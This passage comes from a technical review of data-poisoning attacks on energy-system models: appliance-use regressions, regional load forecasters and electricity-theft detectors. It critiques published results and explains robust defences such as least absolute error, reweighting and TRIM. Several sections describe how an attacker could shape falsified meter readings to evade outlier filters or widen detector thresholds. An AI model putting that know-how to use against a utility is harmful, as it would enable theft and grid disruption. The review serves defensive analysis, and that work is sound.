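The error of OLS rose until the poisoning rate reached 15%, fell at 20% and then rose again. Billah and colleagues attribute this to OLS having no penalty on large weights, which makes it unstable when the inputs are correlated. They may be right, but a single dip could also be due to chance or to an attack that stopped at a poor local maximum. Billah and colleagues do not mention repeating their experiments, whereas Jagielski and colleagues averaged their results over five runs.

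They also translate the results into energy use for one example, in which the appliances really used 580 Wh and the clean model predicted 579.96 Wh. The table shows how much the attack changed that prediction:

| Poisoning rate | LASSO | Ridge | OLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27.46% | 23.25% | 44.07% |
| 2% | 51.62% | 53.11% | 91.10% |
| 3% | 103.65% | 70.64% | 70.61% |
| 4% | 118.17% | 105.28% | 95.17% |
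| 5% | 145.64% | 128.53% | 139.25% |
| 6% | 169.79% | 158.39% | 186.28% |
| 7% | 221.83% | 175.92% | 165.79% |
| 8% | 236.34% | 210.56% | 190.35% |
| 9% | 263.81% | 233.82% | 234.43% |
| 10% | 287.96% | 263.67% | 281.46% |

If these are increases, a 281% change would raise the prediction to about 2,210 Wh in ten minutes. That is an average of 13 kW, compared with 3.5 kW for the true figure.

### A pattern in the table

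From 5% upwards, each of the 18 entries equals the entry four rows above it plus the 4% entry, to within 0.01, in both the preprint and the journal version. For OLS at 5%, the sum is 44.07 + 95.17 = 139.24, and the table has 139.25. For LASSO at 10%, the sum is 169.79 + 118.17 = 287.96, which matches the table exactly.

Separate experiments would be very unlikely to produce this pattern. The OLS column falls by 20.49 percentage points between 2% and 3%, and by the same amount between 6% and 7%. The effects of false points also do not normally simply add up, because the model is refitted to all the points together. In the three-point example from earlier sections, one false point at (3,0) lowers the weight by 0.39, but two lower it by 0.56 rather than 0.78.

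Billah and colleagues do not explain the pattern, but the rows from 5% upwards do not look like separate measurements. The 10% figures follow from the entries for 2% and 4%, so they are not independent evidence of what happens when a tenth of the training data is false.

### Other problems with the example

The clean prediction of 579.96 Wh is only 0.04 Wh from the true value, while Assadian and Assadian's linear regression had a typical error of 91.5 Wh, more than 2,000 times as large. A single prediction can be this close by luck: if the errors followed a normal distribution, about seven of the dataset's 19,735 records would have an error of 0.04 Wh or less. But such a record is not representative, and the table lists the same clean prediction for all three regressions, even though OLS had a slightly lower clean error than the other two.

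It is also unclear how the researchers converted the MSE to percentages. They call the table a translation of their MSE results, but OLS at 5% poisoning and LASSO at 10% have the same MSE, 0.07, and very different changes, 139% and 288%. They also describe OLS as the most affected model, yet LASSO has the largest change at seven of the ten poisoning rates, including 5% and 10%. These results may be consistent, since the MSE averages over many predictions and the table shows only one. But in that case we cannot use the table to judge which regression is the most vulnerable overall.

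The paper gives the largest change as both "up to 287%" and "a factor of 2.87 or more". A 287% increase would multiply the prediction by 3.87, while a factor of 2.87 would be a 187% increase. The text also applies the factor to every regression at a 10% poisoning rate, although the table's entries for OLS and ridge are below 287%.

The reported running times are also surprising. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the optimised attack took 0.25 seconds to construct and the transit attack took 0.35 seconds, although the transit attack only adds numbers to readings. Jagielski and colleagues' gradient attack took more than five minutes on their house-price data. If Billah and colleagues trained on even a third of the UCI records, they would have needed about 350 false points, and the optimised attack would have spent less than a millisecond on each, including refitting the model. They may have used a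 much smaller sample.

### The defences

The paper proposes one defence for each stage: matrix recovery for readings altered in transit, and TRIM for false points in the training set. TRIM kept the MSE of all three regressions within 1% of the clean model's and took 0.02 seconds on average. Jagielski and colleagues report almost the same figures for TRIM on different data. The result is plausible because TRIM works well when the defender knows the number of false points, which this paper gives it as an input.

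The abstract also claims that the defence compares well with "other benchmark techniques", but the reported experiment compares TRIM only with having no defence. The evidence for preferring TRIM to other defences therefore still comes from Jagielski and colleagues, who compared it with several alternatives on non-energy data.

Billah and colleagues illustrate matrix recovery with 50 observations whose temperature readings they had altered, and report that the method separated the true readings from the false changes. The remaining error grew with the poisoning rate and exceeded "0.04%" at a rate of 25%. They do not define this percentage, which could refer to the restored readings or to the model's predictions, so readers cannot tell whether a model trained on the restored data would be accurate.

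The researchers say that the two defences work together, but they evaluated them separately. This matters because TRIM removes only as many points as the defender expects to be false. Suppose an attacker alters 500 of 10,000 true records in transit and then adds 500 false ones. If the defender counts only the added records, TRIM removes at most 500 of the 1,000 corrupted records and leaves at least 500 in the training data. Matrix recovery would have to repair the altered records first. If it missed any, TRIM would either leave them in the data or remove them instead of added records, which would then remain.

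Billah and colleagues suggest that corrupting the data both in transit and during training may increase the damage, but they do not compare the combined attack with either stage alone. They also do not explain how they count the altered readings and the added points in the poisoning rate.

### What still holds

The paper's basic warning does not depend on the doubtful table. Least squares gives large residuals a lot of influence, whether the data describe houses or drug doses. The separately reported MSE results suggest that false points can damage an appliance model too. But the paper does not reliably estimate how much damage a given poisoning rate would do in a home, or establish which of the three regressions is safest.

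In tests that included the UCI appliance data, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found that TRIM generally performed poorly at high poisoning rates. Their tests are not a replication, because they designed their attack to avoid detection, but the results are a reason to doubt that TRIM would stay within 1% of the clean model against every attacker.

The original study would be easy to repeat, because the data are public and linear regression trains quickly. A useful repeat would give the clean model's error in watt-hours, run each stage alone and then both together, and average over several starting points. It should also test the models on later weeks than the training data, as a real forecast would require. It would need to correct two of the algorithms that Billah and colleagues print. The loop for the optimised attack continues while the error is hardly changing, which is when it should stop.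 The condition for the TRIM loop is false at the outset, so the loop would never run and the model would remain fitted to an arbitrary subset of the data.

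## Altered load histories and forecasting methods that resist them

An attacker with access to a utility's load history can raise or lower past readings that the forecasting model will later train on, without knowing anything about the model. Forecasting researchers call this a data integrity attack. Luo, Hong and colleagues (2022) simulate it in *A robust support vector regression model for electric load forecasting* by choosing k% of the hourly loads at random and changing each by p%. In some tests p is the same for every chosen reading, and in others it varies randomly between them. Because the attack adds no readings, k is also the poisoning rate.

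An attacker can make the alteration cruder or subtler by changing its shape. Jiao, Tang and colleagues, in *Ensuring Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting with A Robust Statistical Method*, also test a ramping attack, in which the increase grows steadily over a block of hours and then shrinks. If it grows by 5 percentage points an hour for six hours and then falls at the same rate, the recorded load reaches 30% above its true value without a sudden jump between readings. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, also lists pulse and smooth-curve attacks.

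### What a wrong forecast costs

Raising the recorded loads leads to over-forecasts, which cost the power company first. Luo and colleagues list unnecessary generation, premature equipment upgrades and losses on surplus electricity that the company has to sell. Lowering the recorded loads leads to under-forecasts. The company may then build or schedule too little capacity, which raises its customers' risk of brownouts and blackouts. Where a home uses forecasts to run a battery, the household pays for charging it at the wrong time.

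Few figures exist for the cost of forecasting errors. *STLF Framework*, a paper on short-term forecasting, cites an estimate that one percentage point of extra error would add £10 million a year to operating costs, but the estimate dates from 1984 and is too old to apply to a modern grid. The damage also depends on where the error occurs. *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (2019) uses simulations on standard test grids to study an attacker who alters forecasts at only some points of the network to cause uneconomical generation, overloaded lines or deliberate cuts in supply. That attacker alters a trained model's inputs, but a poisoned model that made the same errors would cause the same problems.

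### Why the median resists and the mean does not

If an attacker raises a random 30% of the readings by 50% each, a forecast equal to the mean rises by 0.3 × 50% = 15%.

A forecast equal to the median is harder to move. Even if every raised reading ends up above the median, half of all the readings must still lie below it, and these all come from the 70% that the attacker left alone. The median therefore cannot exceed the value that 0.5/0.7 = 71.4% of the unaltered readings fall below. Since the attacker chose at random, this is about the 71st percentile of the true readings, whether the increase was 50% or 5,000%. (An attacker who chose the lowest 30% of readings could push the median up to the 80th percentile.)

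The protection weakens as the share of altered readings grows. The limit is the 83rd percentile when the attacker raises 40% of the readings, the 91st at 45% and the 98th at 49%. At 50% there is no limit, because the raised readings are no longer a minority.

Least absolute error regression applies this idea to a model with inputs. It chooses the weights that minimise the sum of the absolute residuals instead of the squared ones:

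$$\min_{w,b}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|y_i-\hat y_i\right|$$

With no inputs, the prediction that minimises the sum of absolute residuals is the median. Raising the prediction by 1 Wh adds 1 Wh to the absolute residual of every reading below it and takes 1 Wh off that of every reading above it, so the sum stops falling when equal numbers of readings lie on each side. With inputs, the model estimates the median load for a given hour, month and temperature. Hong and his co-authors found no ready-made software that could fit such a model with hundreds of weights, so they wrote it as a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem (*Robust regression models for load forecasting*, 2018).

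### Reweighted least squares

The other common remedy keeps the squared residuals but gives suspicious readings less weight. Jiao and colleagues describe the classic version, due to the statistician Peter Huber:

1. Fit an ordinary least squares regression and calculate the residuals.
2. Estimate the normal spread of the residuals by dividing the median absolute residual by 0.6745.
3. Divide each residual by this spread. A reading whose scaled residual $e$ is at most 1.345 in size keeps a weight of 1, and any other gets a weight of $1.345/|e|$.
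4. Refit with these weights, and repeat from step 2 until the results settle.

In an example with ten readings, the true mean is 100 kWh. Seven readings are genuine and run from 97 to 103 in steps of 1, and the attacker has raised the other three from 100 to 150. The first fit predicts the mean of the altered data, 115. The median absolute residual is 16.5, so the estimated spread is 24.5. Each false reading has a residual of 35, or 1.43 times the spread, and gets a weight of 0.94. Refitting lowers the prediction only to 114.4, and after further rounds it settles at 108.8. Minimising the absolute error instead predicts the median, 101.5.

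Huber's method does badly here because it measures residuals from a line that the false readings have moved. The genuine readings then have large residuals too, which inflates the estimated spread and makes the false readings look ordinary. The bisquare version reduces weights faster as residuals grow and gives no weight to readings far enough from the line, but it can start from the same bad fit. Once more than half the readings are false, even the median absolute residual can come from a false reading.

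Jiao and colleagues replace the fixed threshold with a fixed share, so the method always gives less weight to a set proportion of readings, such as the 20% with the largest residuals. In their simulations this gave much lower errors than Huber's method when the attack was large, but the analyst must choose the share in advance. *Cyberattack-resilient load forecasting with adaptive robust regression* (2022) estimates from the data what share of readings was altered and removes that many, much as iTrim does. *Robust regression for electricity demand forecasting against cyberattacks* (2023) also finds that methods that adapt their settings to the data generally do much better than those that keep them fixed.

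### Tests on regional load

The main experiments use data from the Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2012, which contain temperatures and hourly load for 20 zones of an American grid. In *Benchmarking robustness of load forecasting models under data integrity attacks*, Luo, Hong and Fang (2018) multiplied randomly chosen loads by random factors, trained four kinds of model on the altered data and forecast a year ahead. Support vector regression was the most robust, closely followed by ordinary linear regression, then neural networks. Fuzzy interaction regression, which represents the weights as ranges, was the least robust. None of the four gave satisfactory forecasts under large attacks.

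Hong, Luo and Fang then tried least absolute error and two kinds of reweighted least squares. All three were more robust than the original four, and least absolute error was the best. But according to Luo and colleagues' 2022 paper, none of them could forecast accurately under large attacks, especially those that altered more than 40% of the data.

The 2022 paper compares these methods with a new one, a weighted support vector model. The researchers trained each model on the total load of the 20 zones in 2005 and 2006 and tested it on unaltered data from 2007. They changed each altered reading by a percentage drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of +50% and a standard deviation of 50 percentage points. Every model used the same 289 variables, built from the hour, weekday, month, temperature and a long-term trend. The table shows the average MAPE over ten runs.

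| Share altered | Ordinary least squares | Reweighted (bisquare) | Least absolute error | Standard support vector | Weighted support vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 5.3% | 5.3% | 6.3% | 5.4% |
| 40% | 17.4% | 5.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 22.7% | 10.4% | 6.0% | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 60% | 27.4% | 21.9% | 10.4% | 12.9% | 5.8% |
| 70% | 32.5% | 29.2% | 20.6% | 19.8% | 9.6% |
| 80% | 37.2% | 35.3% | 31.2% | 28.7% | 19.3% |
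| 90% | 42.0% | 41.0% | 39.6% | 37.3% | 32.1% |

Ordinary least squares behaves much like the mean in the earlier example. Increasing 40% of readings by an average of 50% should raise forecasts by about 20%, and the actual error was 17.4%.

Least absolute error seems to withstand changes to more than half of the readings, partly because of how the researchers designed the attack. About 16% of the random changes are negative, so when the attacker alters 50% of the readings, 42% of all readings go up and 8% go down, partly offsetting the increases. When the attacker alters 60%, the share that goes up passes one half, and the error jumps from 6.0% to 10.4%.

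Fixed changes are harder for reweighting to handle. In another test, the attacker lowered 40% of the readings by the same percentage. With a reduction of 60%, the error was 24.6% for ordinary least squares, 23.9% for reweighted least squares and 8.2% for least absolute error. Reweighting hardly helped because the false readings were consistent with one another. If the true load is 100 and 40% of readings fall to 40, the first fit lies at 76, which is 24 below the true readings and 36 above the false ones, so neither group stands out much. As expected from the percentile argument, the error for least absolute error rose only from 7.4% to 8.2% when the reduction increased from 20% to 60%.

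Small attacks are much easier to resist. When the attacker altered 5% of readings by an average of +200%, the error of ordinary least squares nearly doubled to 10.0%, but the errors of the other four methods did not rise.

### The weighted support vector model

Standard support vector regression ignores residuals smaller than a chosen tolerance and counts larger ones in proportion to their size, so a single extreme reading has less influence than in least squares. Luo and colleagues add squares of the inputs, which lets the model follow curves, and give each reading a weight. To set the weights, they first fit a least absolute error regression. Let $|r_i|$ be the absolute residual of reading $i$, $m$ the median of these values, and $d$ the median distance of the values from $m$. The weight is

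$$\beta_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\big|\,|r_i|-m\,\big|}{d}\right)$$

If $m$ is 50 MW and $d$ is 25 MW, a reading with a residual of 75 MW gets a weight of 0.37, while one with a residual of 500 MW gets a weight of about 0.00000002 and has almost no effect on the fit. The formula also penalises readings that fit unusually well, so a reading exactly on the line gets a weight of only 0.14. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that some genuine readings may get low weights, but in their tests without an attack, the model was almost as accurate as the others.

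The model's low error in the table when most readings are false depends on those false readings differing from one another. When the researchers altered 70% of readings by an average of 50% but halved the standard deviation to 25 percentage points, the model's error rose from 9.6% to 28.3%, not much better than the 32.4% of ordinary least squares. With a standard deviation of 150 points, its error was only 6.6%, but that attack is unrealistic because it would make about 11% of the loads in the training data negative, and the simplest check would catch them.

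No method that uses only the load history can always recover the true load. If an attacker raises 70% of readings by exactly 50%, the data look the same as if the true load had been 50% higher and someone had lowered the other 30% of readings by a third. A utility would need outside evidence, such as billing records or a separate meter on the supply line, to tell which happened.

Within these limits, the model performed well on other data. The researchers altered 70% of the readings in each of the 20 zones, mostly downwards and by 30% on average. The weighted model had the lowest error in 18 zones, and the least absolute error method did best in the other two. In the same test on New England data, covering eight zones and their total, the weighted model's errors ranged from 4.9% to 11.8%, compared with 8.3% to 12.9% for least absolute error and 17.8% to 22.2% for ordinary least squares.

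### The self-scaled method

Fitting a least absolute error regression can be slow on large datasets, and the weighted support vector model has to start with one. Song and Wang (2025), in *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection*, avoid this step. They give every reading its own correction $z_i$, which should be zero for genuine readings. Ideally, the method would penalise the number of non-zero corrections, but this is hard to optimise because the number changes in jumps. They instead divide each correction by the reading's residual $r_i$ and minimise

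$$\frac12\sum_i (r_i-z_i)^2+\delta\sum_i\left|\frac{z_i}{r_i}\right|$$

where $\delta$ sets how large a residual must be to count as suspicious. For a large error, the correction nearly equals the residual, so the ratio is close to 1 and the second sum roughly counts the false readings.

For a given prediction, the best correction is zero if the residual is at most $\sqrt\delta$, and $r_i-\delta/r_i$ otherwise. Substituting this back gives each reading a loss of $r_i^2/2$ up to the threshold and $\delta-\delta^2/(2r_i^2)$ beyond it. With a threshold of 10, residuals of 10, 20 and 50 give losses of 50, 87.5 and 98, compared with 50, 200 and 1,250 in least squares. The loss from a single reading never exceeds 100, so moving the prediction towards an extreme reading reduces the loss only slightly.

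The method also keeps every reading, so a poor first fit does less harm than in methods that remove every reading with a large residual. A genuine reading regains its influence if a later fit moves closer to it.

Song and Wang found that all the robust methods they tested on synthetic data tolerated fewer false readings as the number of inputs grew. Load models have many inputs (theirs has 285), so Song and Wang add a preliminary stage that fits the model to a smaller number of combined inputs carrying most of the variation. The result is the starting point for the full fit.

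They trained this two-stage version on New England load from 2013 and 2014 and tested it on 2015. Without an attack, its average error over ten regional series was 4.10%, almost the same as ordinary regression's. They then altered up to 80% of the training loads and report that the method made forecasts substantially more robust. But they give the attack results only as charts, and the preprint is unfinished, with placeholder text where its conclusion should be. In synthetic tests, they compared the method with least absolute error and several others, but not with the weighted support vector model, so those tests do not show which of the two newer methods is better.

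### Attackers who plan for the filter

Random changes are a mild test because the attacker does not try to avoid detection. Liang, He and Chen (2019), in *Poisoning Attack on Load Forecasting*, optimise the false data against a forecaster that has outlier detection. For linear regression, they derive a formula that quickly estimates, without retraining, how each change to the data alters the model's weights. A search procedure uses the formula to look for damaging changes. They then use this attack as the basis for attacks on other models, including neural networks. On the 2012 competition data, the method corrupted the forecasts despite the outlier detection. According to Agah and colleagues, it worked when the attackers altered the load, the temperature or both.

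An attacker who can predict which readings a filter will reject can look for the most damaging changes that it will accept. Suppose a utility rejects any reading more than 20% away from the expected value. An attacker who controls the whole history could set every reading 19% too high, and the filter would reject none of them. If the utility calculates the expected values from the same history, they will rise too, which leaves room for further increases. A simple filter therefore limits the size of each change but not the combined effect of many changes. Hong (2019), in *Descriptive analytics based anomaly detection for cybersecure load forecasting*, likewise warns that a coordinated attack can defeat existing outlier detection.

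Robust regression has a similar weakness. When Luo and colleagues altered every reading by a random amount averaging +15%, the errors of all five methods rose to between 11.3% and 12.8%. The robust methods had no unaltered readings left to fit.

Training on deliberately altered examples, a common defence against evasion, does not solve the problem of a poisoned load history. Tang, Jiao and colleagues, in *Enabling Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting through Adversarial Machine Learning*, train a neural network on falsified inputs paired with the true loads, so that it forecasts better when given false inputs. This requires the utility to have the true loads, which a poisoned history does not contain.

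### From a region to a single home

All these experiments forecast the load of whole zones or regions, not individual homes. A region's load is smooth because the variations of thousands of households average out, whereas one home's load jumps whenever someone turns on the oven. False readings are therefore harder to find in a single home's data. If a regional model's residuals have a standard deviation of 6% of the load, a 50% increase is more than eight standard deviations and stands out. If the standard deviation for a home is 50%, the same increase is only one standard deviation, and many genuine readings differ from the forecast by more than that.

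The same noise means the attack adds less error to the home's own forecast than to the region's. Raising 30% of readings by 50% biases a least-squares forecast upward by about 15%. This increases the typical error from 6% to about 16% for the region, but only from 50% to 52% for the home.

Robust methods also help less in a home than across a region. With normally distributed residuals, the attack raises both means by 15%, but it raises the region's median by about 3% and the home's by about 11%. The home's median rises more because its genuine and raised readings overlap more. Least absolute error has another drawback for households, whose load is usually low with short peaks. If a home uses 0.2 kWh in each of nine hours and 3 kWh in the tenth, its median is 0.2 kWh an hour but its mean is 0.48. A utility that added up the median forecasts of many such homes would badly underestimate their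 total demand, even without an attack.

One non-residential zone in the 2012 data gives a rough idea of how an attack affects forecasts of erratic load. The five methods had errors of 139% to 164% there before any attack. After Luo and colleagues altered readings, mostly by lowering them, the errors fell to between 110% and 125%. MAPE penalises forecasts that are far too high more than forecasts that are far too low, so the attack improved the score by lowering the forecasts, without making the models more useful. A household test that relied on MAPE could miss a damaging attack for the same reason.

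An attack on many homes at once is more serious because it can push all their forecasts in the same direction. If 10,000 homes each have a forecast error of 50% and the errors are independent, the error in their average is 0.5%. Real errors cancel less completely because they partly move together, for example in bad weather. But if an attack makes every home's forecast 15% too high, the forecast for the whole group is also 15% too high. A utility that builds its regional forecast from household models could therefore have a large error in the total even though no single home's forecast looks unusual.

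## Poisoning theft and anomaly detectors

A utility can soon check a load forecast against the load it measures. It gets much less feedback on a theft detector. If the detector does not flag a customer, the utility does not learn whether the customer was honest unless it inspects the home or compares customers' readings with those from a meter on the supply line. The utility usually labels unflagged customers "honest" and trains the next detector on their readings.

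Suppose that 100 of a utility's 1,000 customers steal electricity. Sixty of them report zero for hours at a time, and the other 40 lower every reading by a third. The detector catches all of the first group and none of the second. When the utility retrains it, all 40 customers with lowered readings are labelled "honest" in the training data. Only 4.3% of the "honest" labels are false (40 of 940), but they all belong to customers using the method that the detector already misses.

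Inspections do not always correct the labels. According to *The Challenge of Non-Technical Loss Detection using Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a survey of theft detection, a customer may bribe or threaten the technician, or hide the fraud too well to find. *Understanding Electricity-Theft Behavior via Multi-Source Data* (2020) reports that its model selected 20 customers in China for inspection. Inspectors confirmed three as thieves, and staff strongly suspected six more but found no clear evidence. If the grid company recorded those six as honest, its next detector could learn from false labels.

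*Robust Electricity Theft Detection against Data Poisoning Attacks in Smart Grids* (Takiddin, Ismail and colleagues, 2021) calls any such false label a data poisoning attack, even if the thief only wanted a smaller bill. Under the definition used so far, that thief would not count as a poisoner. A deliberate attacker can choose readings that do more damage.

### Lowering readings day by day

In *Evaluating Electricity Theft Detectors in Smart Grid Networks*, an early study of deliberate attacks, Mashima and Cárdenas (2012) assumed that a thief exploits regular retraining. They used six months of 15-minute readings from 108 homes and businesses, and retrained five detectors every day on the previous 28 days. Their attacker knew each detector's algorithm and settings, and each day reported the lowest consumption that would not raise an alarm. Those false readings then entered the training data.

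The simplest detector raises an alarm if a day's average is below the lowest daily average of the previous 28 days. If a customer used only 8 kWh on one day while away, a thief in that home can report 8 kWh every day without raising an alarm. With honest readings, the limit would rise once that day was more than 28 days old, but the thief's reports of 8 kWh keep it low.

The best detector before contamination used an ARMA model, which forecasts each reading from earlier readings and forecast errors. It raises an alarm when readings average too far below the forecasts. With about 4% false alarms, it limited a thief to 38% of the customer's bill. The worst detector was the local outlier factor, which flags days unlike the other days in the training data. It let a thief take 77% of the bill, with about 5% false alarms.

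Contamination affected the ARMA detector most and the local outlier factor least. Mashima and Cárdenas suggest that an ARMA model trained on falling readings treats a further fall as normal. A detector that adapts quickly to legitimate changes in a household's consumption can therefore also adapt to theft. But the local outlier factor allowed so much theft even without contamination that its resistance to contamination is not enough reason for a utility to choose it.

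To detect poisoning, the researchers fitted a straight line to each customer's training data. A downward line that explained more than 60% of the variation was a good sign of contamination. The attacks that did not meet this criterion had all reduced readings to zero, which many utilities already flag. An honest customer's use might also fall steadily in spring as the heating switches off, so a utility would need to allow for the season. A patient thief could hide a slower decline in the normal daily variation. Lowering readings by 1% a day would still halve them in 69 days, although the thief would save less in the meantime.

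### False labels in the Irish data

Takiddin and colleagues measured how false labels affect detectors trained on half-hourly readings from 3,000 homes in the Irish smart-meter trial. They treated all the real readings as honest and created false ones using six methods. The table shows these methods applied to a home that uses 2, 3, 4 and 7 kWh in the four quarters of a day.

| Method | Reported use, kWh | Total |
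|---|---|---|
| Report a fixed fraction (here, half) | 1, 1.5, 2, 3.5 | 8 |
| Report a varying fraction | 0.4, 1.8, 1.6, 4.9 | 8.7 |
| Report zero for part of the day | 2, 3, 4, 0 | 9 |
| Report the daily average throughout | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 16 |
| Report a varying fraction of that average | 0.8, 2.4, 1.6, 2.8 | 7.6 |
| Reverse the order of the readings | 7, 4, 3, 2 | 16 |

Two of the methods leave the total at 16 kWh, so they save money only if the price changes during the day.

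The researchers then gave false "honest" labels to theft data from 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of customers. They chose this range because their detectors missed 6% to 20% of theft even when trained on correct labels. But those figures are shares of theft, not of all customers. If 50 of 1,000 customers steal and the detector misses 20% of them, only 10 of the 960 customers labelled "honest" are thieves, or about 1%. Falsely labelling 30% of customers requires either very widespread theft or an attacker who can edit labels.

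The table shows results with all labels correct and with 30% of them false. A shared detector trains on data from all customers, while a per-customer detector trains on data from one home.

| Detector | Detection rate, shared | False alarm rate, shared | Detection rate, per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 82.2% → 66.8% | 17.6% → 33.3% | 79.1% → 62.0% |
| Support vector machine | 89.2% → 73.7% | 10.2% → 25.7% | 87.1% → 70.8% |
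| Recurrent network | 92.4% → 78.5% | 6.8% → 20.6% | 90.0% → 74.2% |
| Autoencoder | 94.1% → 80.8% | 5.2% → 18.4% | 92.0% → 76.7% |
| Averaged ensemble | 94.6% → 81.3% | 4.8% → 17.8% | not reported |
| Sequential ensemble | 95.2% → 92.2% | 2.9% → 5.8% | not reported |

The autoencoder was the best single detector. It learns to compress and reconstruct days of honest consumption, and flags as theft any day it reconstructs badly. If its training data include theft labelled "honest", it also learns to reconstruct some theft well.

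The extra false alarms could cost a utility more than the missed thieves. Suppose the autoencoder checks one day's readings from each of 10,000 customers, 100 of whom are stealing. With correct labels, it flags 94 thieves and 515 honest customers. With 30% false labels, it flags 81 thieves and 1,822 honest customers, so the share of flagged customers who are thieves falls from about 15% to 4%.

The rise in false alarms is surprising, because every false label in this experiment marks theft as honest, which should make a detector more lenient. For example, if 60% of the days with a certain pattern are theft, and 30% of those theft days are labelled honest, only 42% of the days with that pattern are labelled theft in the training data. A detector that follows the majority then stops flagging the pattern, so it misses more theft but raises fewer false alarms.

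For every detector in the table, the false alarm rate is close to the share of theft missed, with or without false labels, which suggests that the detectors operate at a point that balances the two errors. For the autoencoder, the researchers chose the threshold from a curve that compares detections with false alarms, which requires correctly labelled examples. A utility with false labels could not draw that curve accurately. It might keep its old threshold instead, and have fewer false alarms but miss more theft than the table shows.

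Random forests resisted false labels much better in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), a study of image classifiers. Flipping up to 20% of the labels on handwritten digits lowered a random forest's accuracy by at most 0.75 percentage points and logistic regression's by up to 7. In the Irish data, 20% false labels cut the random forest's detection rate by 9.5 points. A utility therefore can't assume that a model that resists false labels on images will also resist them on meter readings.

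### Shared and per-customer detectors

Shared detectors did better than detectors trained on one home, both with and without false labels. Takiddin and colleagues attribute this to the amount of data. With ten customers and 10% false labels, a shared detector has about 216,000 correctly labelled readings, compared with about 21,600 for a single-home detector. The share of false labels is the same, but the shared detector is trained on many more examples of honest behaviour.

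Comparing single-home and shared detectors at the same poisoning rate understates the advantage of shared ones. A thief who controls one meter can falsify 30% of the training data for that home's own detector, or all of it. In a shared detector trained on 3,000 homes, the same thief controls about 0.03% of the data and would need the meters of 900 homes to reach 30%. However, an attacker who gains access to the shared training set can weaken detection for every home.

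### The sequential ensemble

The most robust detector connects several networks in series. The autoencoder passes its reconstruction of each day to a recurrent network, which looks for patterns over time. A final set of layers classifies the day as honest use or theft. The averaged ensemble uses the same kinds of network in parallel and combines their outputs. When 30% of the labels were false, the ensemble's detection rate was only half a percentage point above the autoencoder's.

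The arrangement therefore seems to matter more than the components. Takiddin and colleagues write that each stage extracts more distinctive features from the output of the one before. This could explain the higher accuracy on correct labels, but not why the network learns so little from the false ones, since a more flexible network can also fit false labels more closely. One possible reason is that most theft examples still have the right label, so a network that clearly separates theft from honest use can fit the majority without fitting the exceptions.

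An attacker could exploit that by concentrating false labels on one theft method. Suppose the six methods are equally common and 10% of all theft examples have false labels. If the false labels are spread evenly, 90% of the examples of each method are still correct. If they all fall on one method, 60% of that method's examples are labelled "honest", and a detector that follows the majority will classify it as honest. In the example of the 40 undetected thieves, the false labels were concentrated without any planning. The Irish experiment did not test concentrated false labels or an attacker who adapts to the ensemble.

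The way the researchers balanced their data may also have inflated the results. For detectors trained on both honest and theft examples, they generated extra honest examples from similar real ones before splitting the data into training and test sets, so a generated day in the test set can closely resemble a training day. This affects the absolute detection rates more clearly than the comparison between detectors. All the theft was also simulated.

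*Detection of Electricity Theft False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grids* (Takiddin, Ismail and Serpedin, 2022) tested a similar ensemble on equal parts of simple theft, evasion attacks and false labels. As the attacks grew from 15% to 50% of the dataset, the ensemble's detection rate fell from 92.7% to 87.6%, and the autoencoder's from 87.1% to 71.3%. The evasion attacks used the detection model's gradients, but the false labels again came from ordinary undetected theft. Because the study mixed the three kinds of attack, its results do not show how much of the drop the false labels caused.

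### A detector that watches a whole neighbourhood

Some detectors need no theft labels. They learn what is normal for a group of homes and raise an alarm when the group's readings move too far from it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used hourly readings from 200 Pecan Street homes to attack one such detector, which reports that someone in the neighbourhood is falsifying readings but doesn't identify who.

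For each day, the detector divides the harmonic mean of the homes' consumption by the ordinary mean. The harmonic mean is the number of homes divided by the sum of the reciprocals of their readings. If every home doubles its use, both means double and the ratio stays the same, so weather that affects all homes alike has little effect. If four homes each use 1 kW, the ratio is 1. If one of them reports 0.5 kW instead, the harmonic mean falls to 0.8 and the ordinary mean to 0.875, so the ratio drops to about 0.91. These examples use raw readings, but the detector first transforms the readings to make them less skewed.

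The detector turns these ratios into alarms in four steps:

1. For each calendar day, it averages the ratios from the training years and sets a band around that average.
2. It records how far each day's ratio lies above or below the band, or zero if the ratio is inside.
3. It adds up these amounts over a sliding window of days to give a running total.
4. It learns an upper threshold from the positive totals and a lower one from the negative totals. A new total outside the thresholds raises an alarm.

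A poisoning attacker wants to push the two thresholds apart, so that later theft stays between them.

### Two ways to widen the thresholds

The first attack changes the stored running totals directly and requires full knowledge of the detector. The attacker calculates how strongly each total affects the loss that the detector minimises when it learns a threshold. The attacker then moves the totals away from zero by a fixed amount, one at a time, starting with the most influential, until the threshold reaches a target or the attacker has made the maximum number of changes allowed. Each change is smaller than the largest honest total, so the false values do not look extreme. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested attacks on 4 to 40 totals. In the largest attacks, they also replaced totals of zero with small random values, which brought more points into the threshold calculation.

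The second attack lowers the readings of randomly chosen meters, and the attacker needs no knowledge of the detector. The researchers lowered readings by an average of 50 to 300 watts for three months of 2014 and left the 2015 readings unchanged. The lower threshold fell, as they expected, but the upper one also rose, which they had not expected.

This happens because the detector averages the two years. Suppose the true ratio for a certain day is 0.80 in both years and the band extends 0.03 on either side of the average. If the attack lowers the 2014 ratio to 0.70, the average becomes 0.75 and the band runs from 0.72 to 0.78. The false 2014 ratio is 0.02 below the band, and the true 2015 ratio is 0.02 above it. Over seven such days, the running totals reach −0.14 in 2014 and +0.14 in 2015. The detector treats both as normal variation and widens both thresholds.

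Lowering the readings by the same amount in both years would bring the average down to 0.70 along with the ratios, so neither year would lie outside the band. The thresholds would not change, but the detector would treat the lowered readings as normal and might flag honest ones.

### Limiting the influence of large errors

Learning a threshold is like fitting a regression with no inputs, because the detector chooses the one number that minimises the total loss. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried to make this choice more robust by changing the loss function. They use the influence function, which is the slope of the loss and measures how hard a point pulls on the threshold. For a point at distance $s$ from the threshold and a scale $b$ chosen in advance, the influence functions of the Huber and Cauchy losses are

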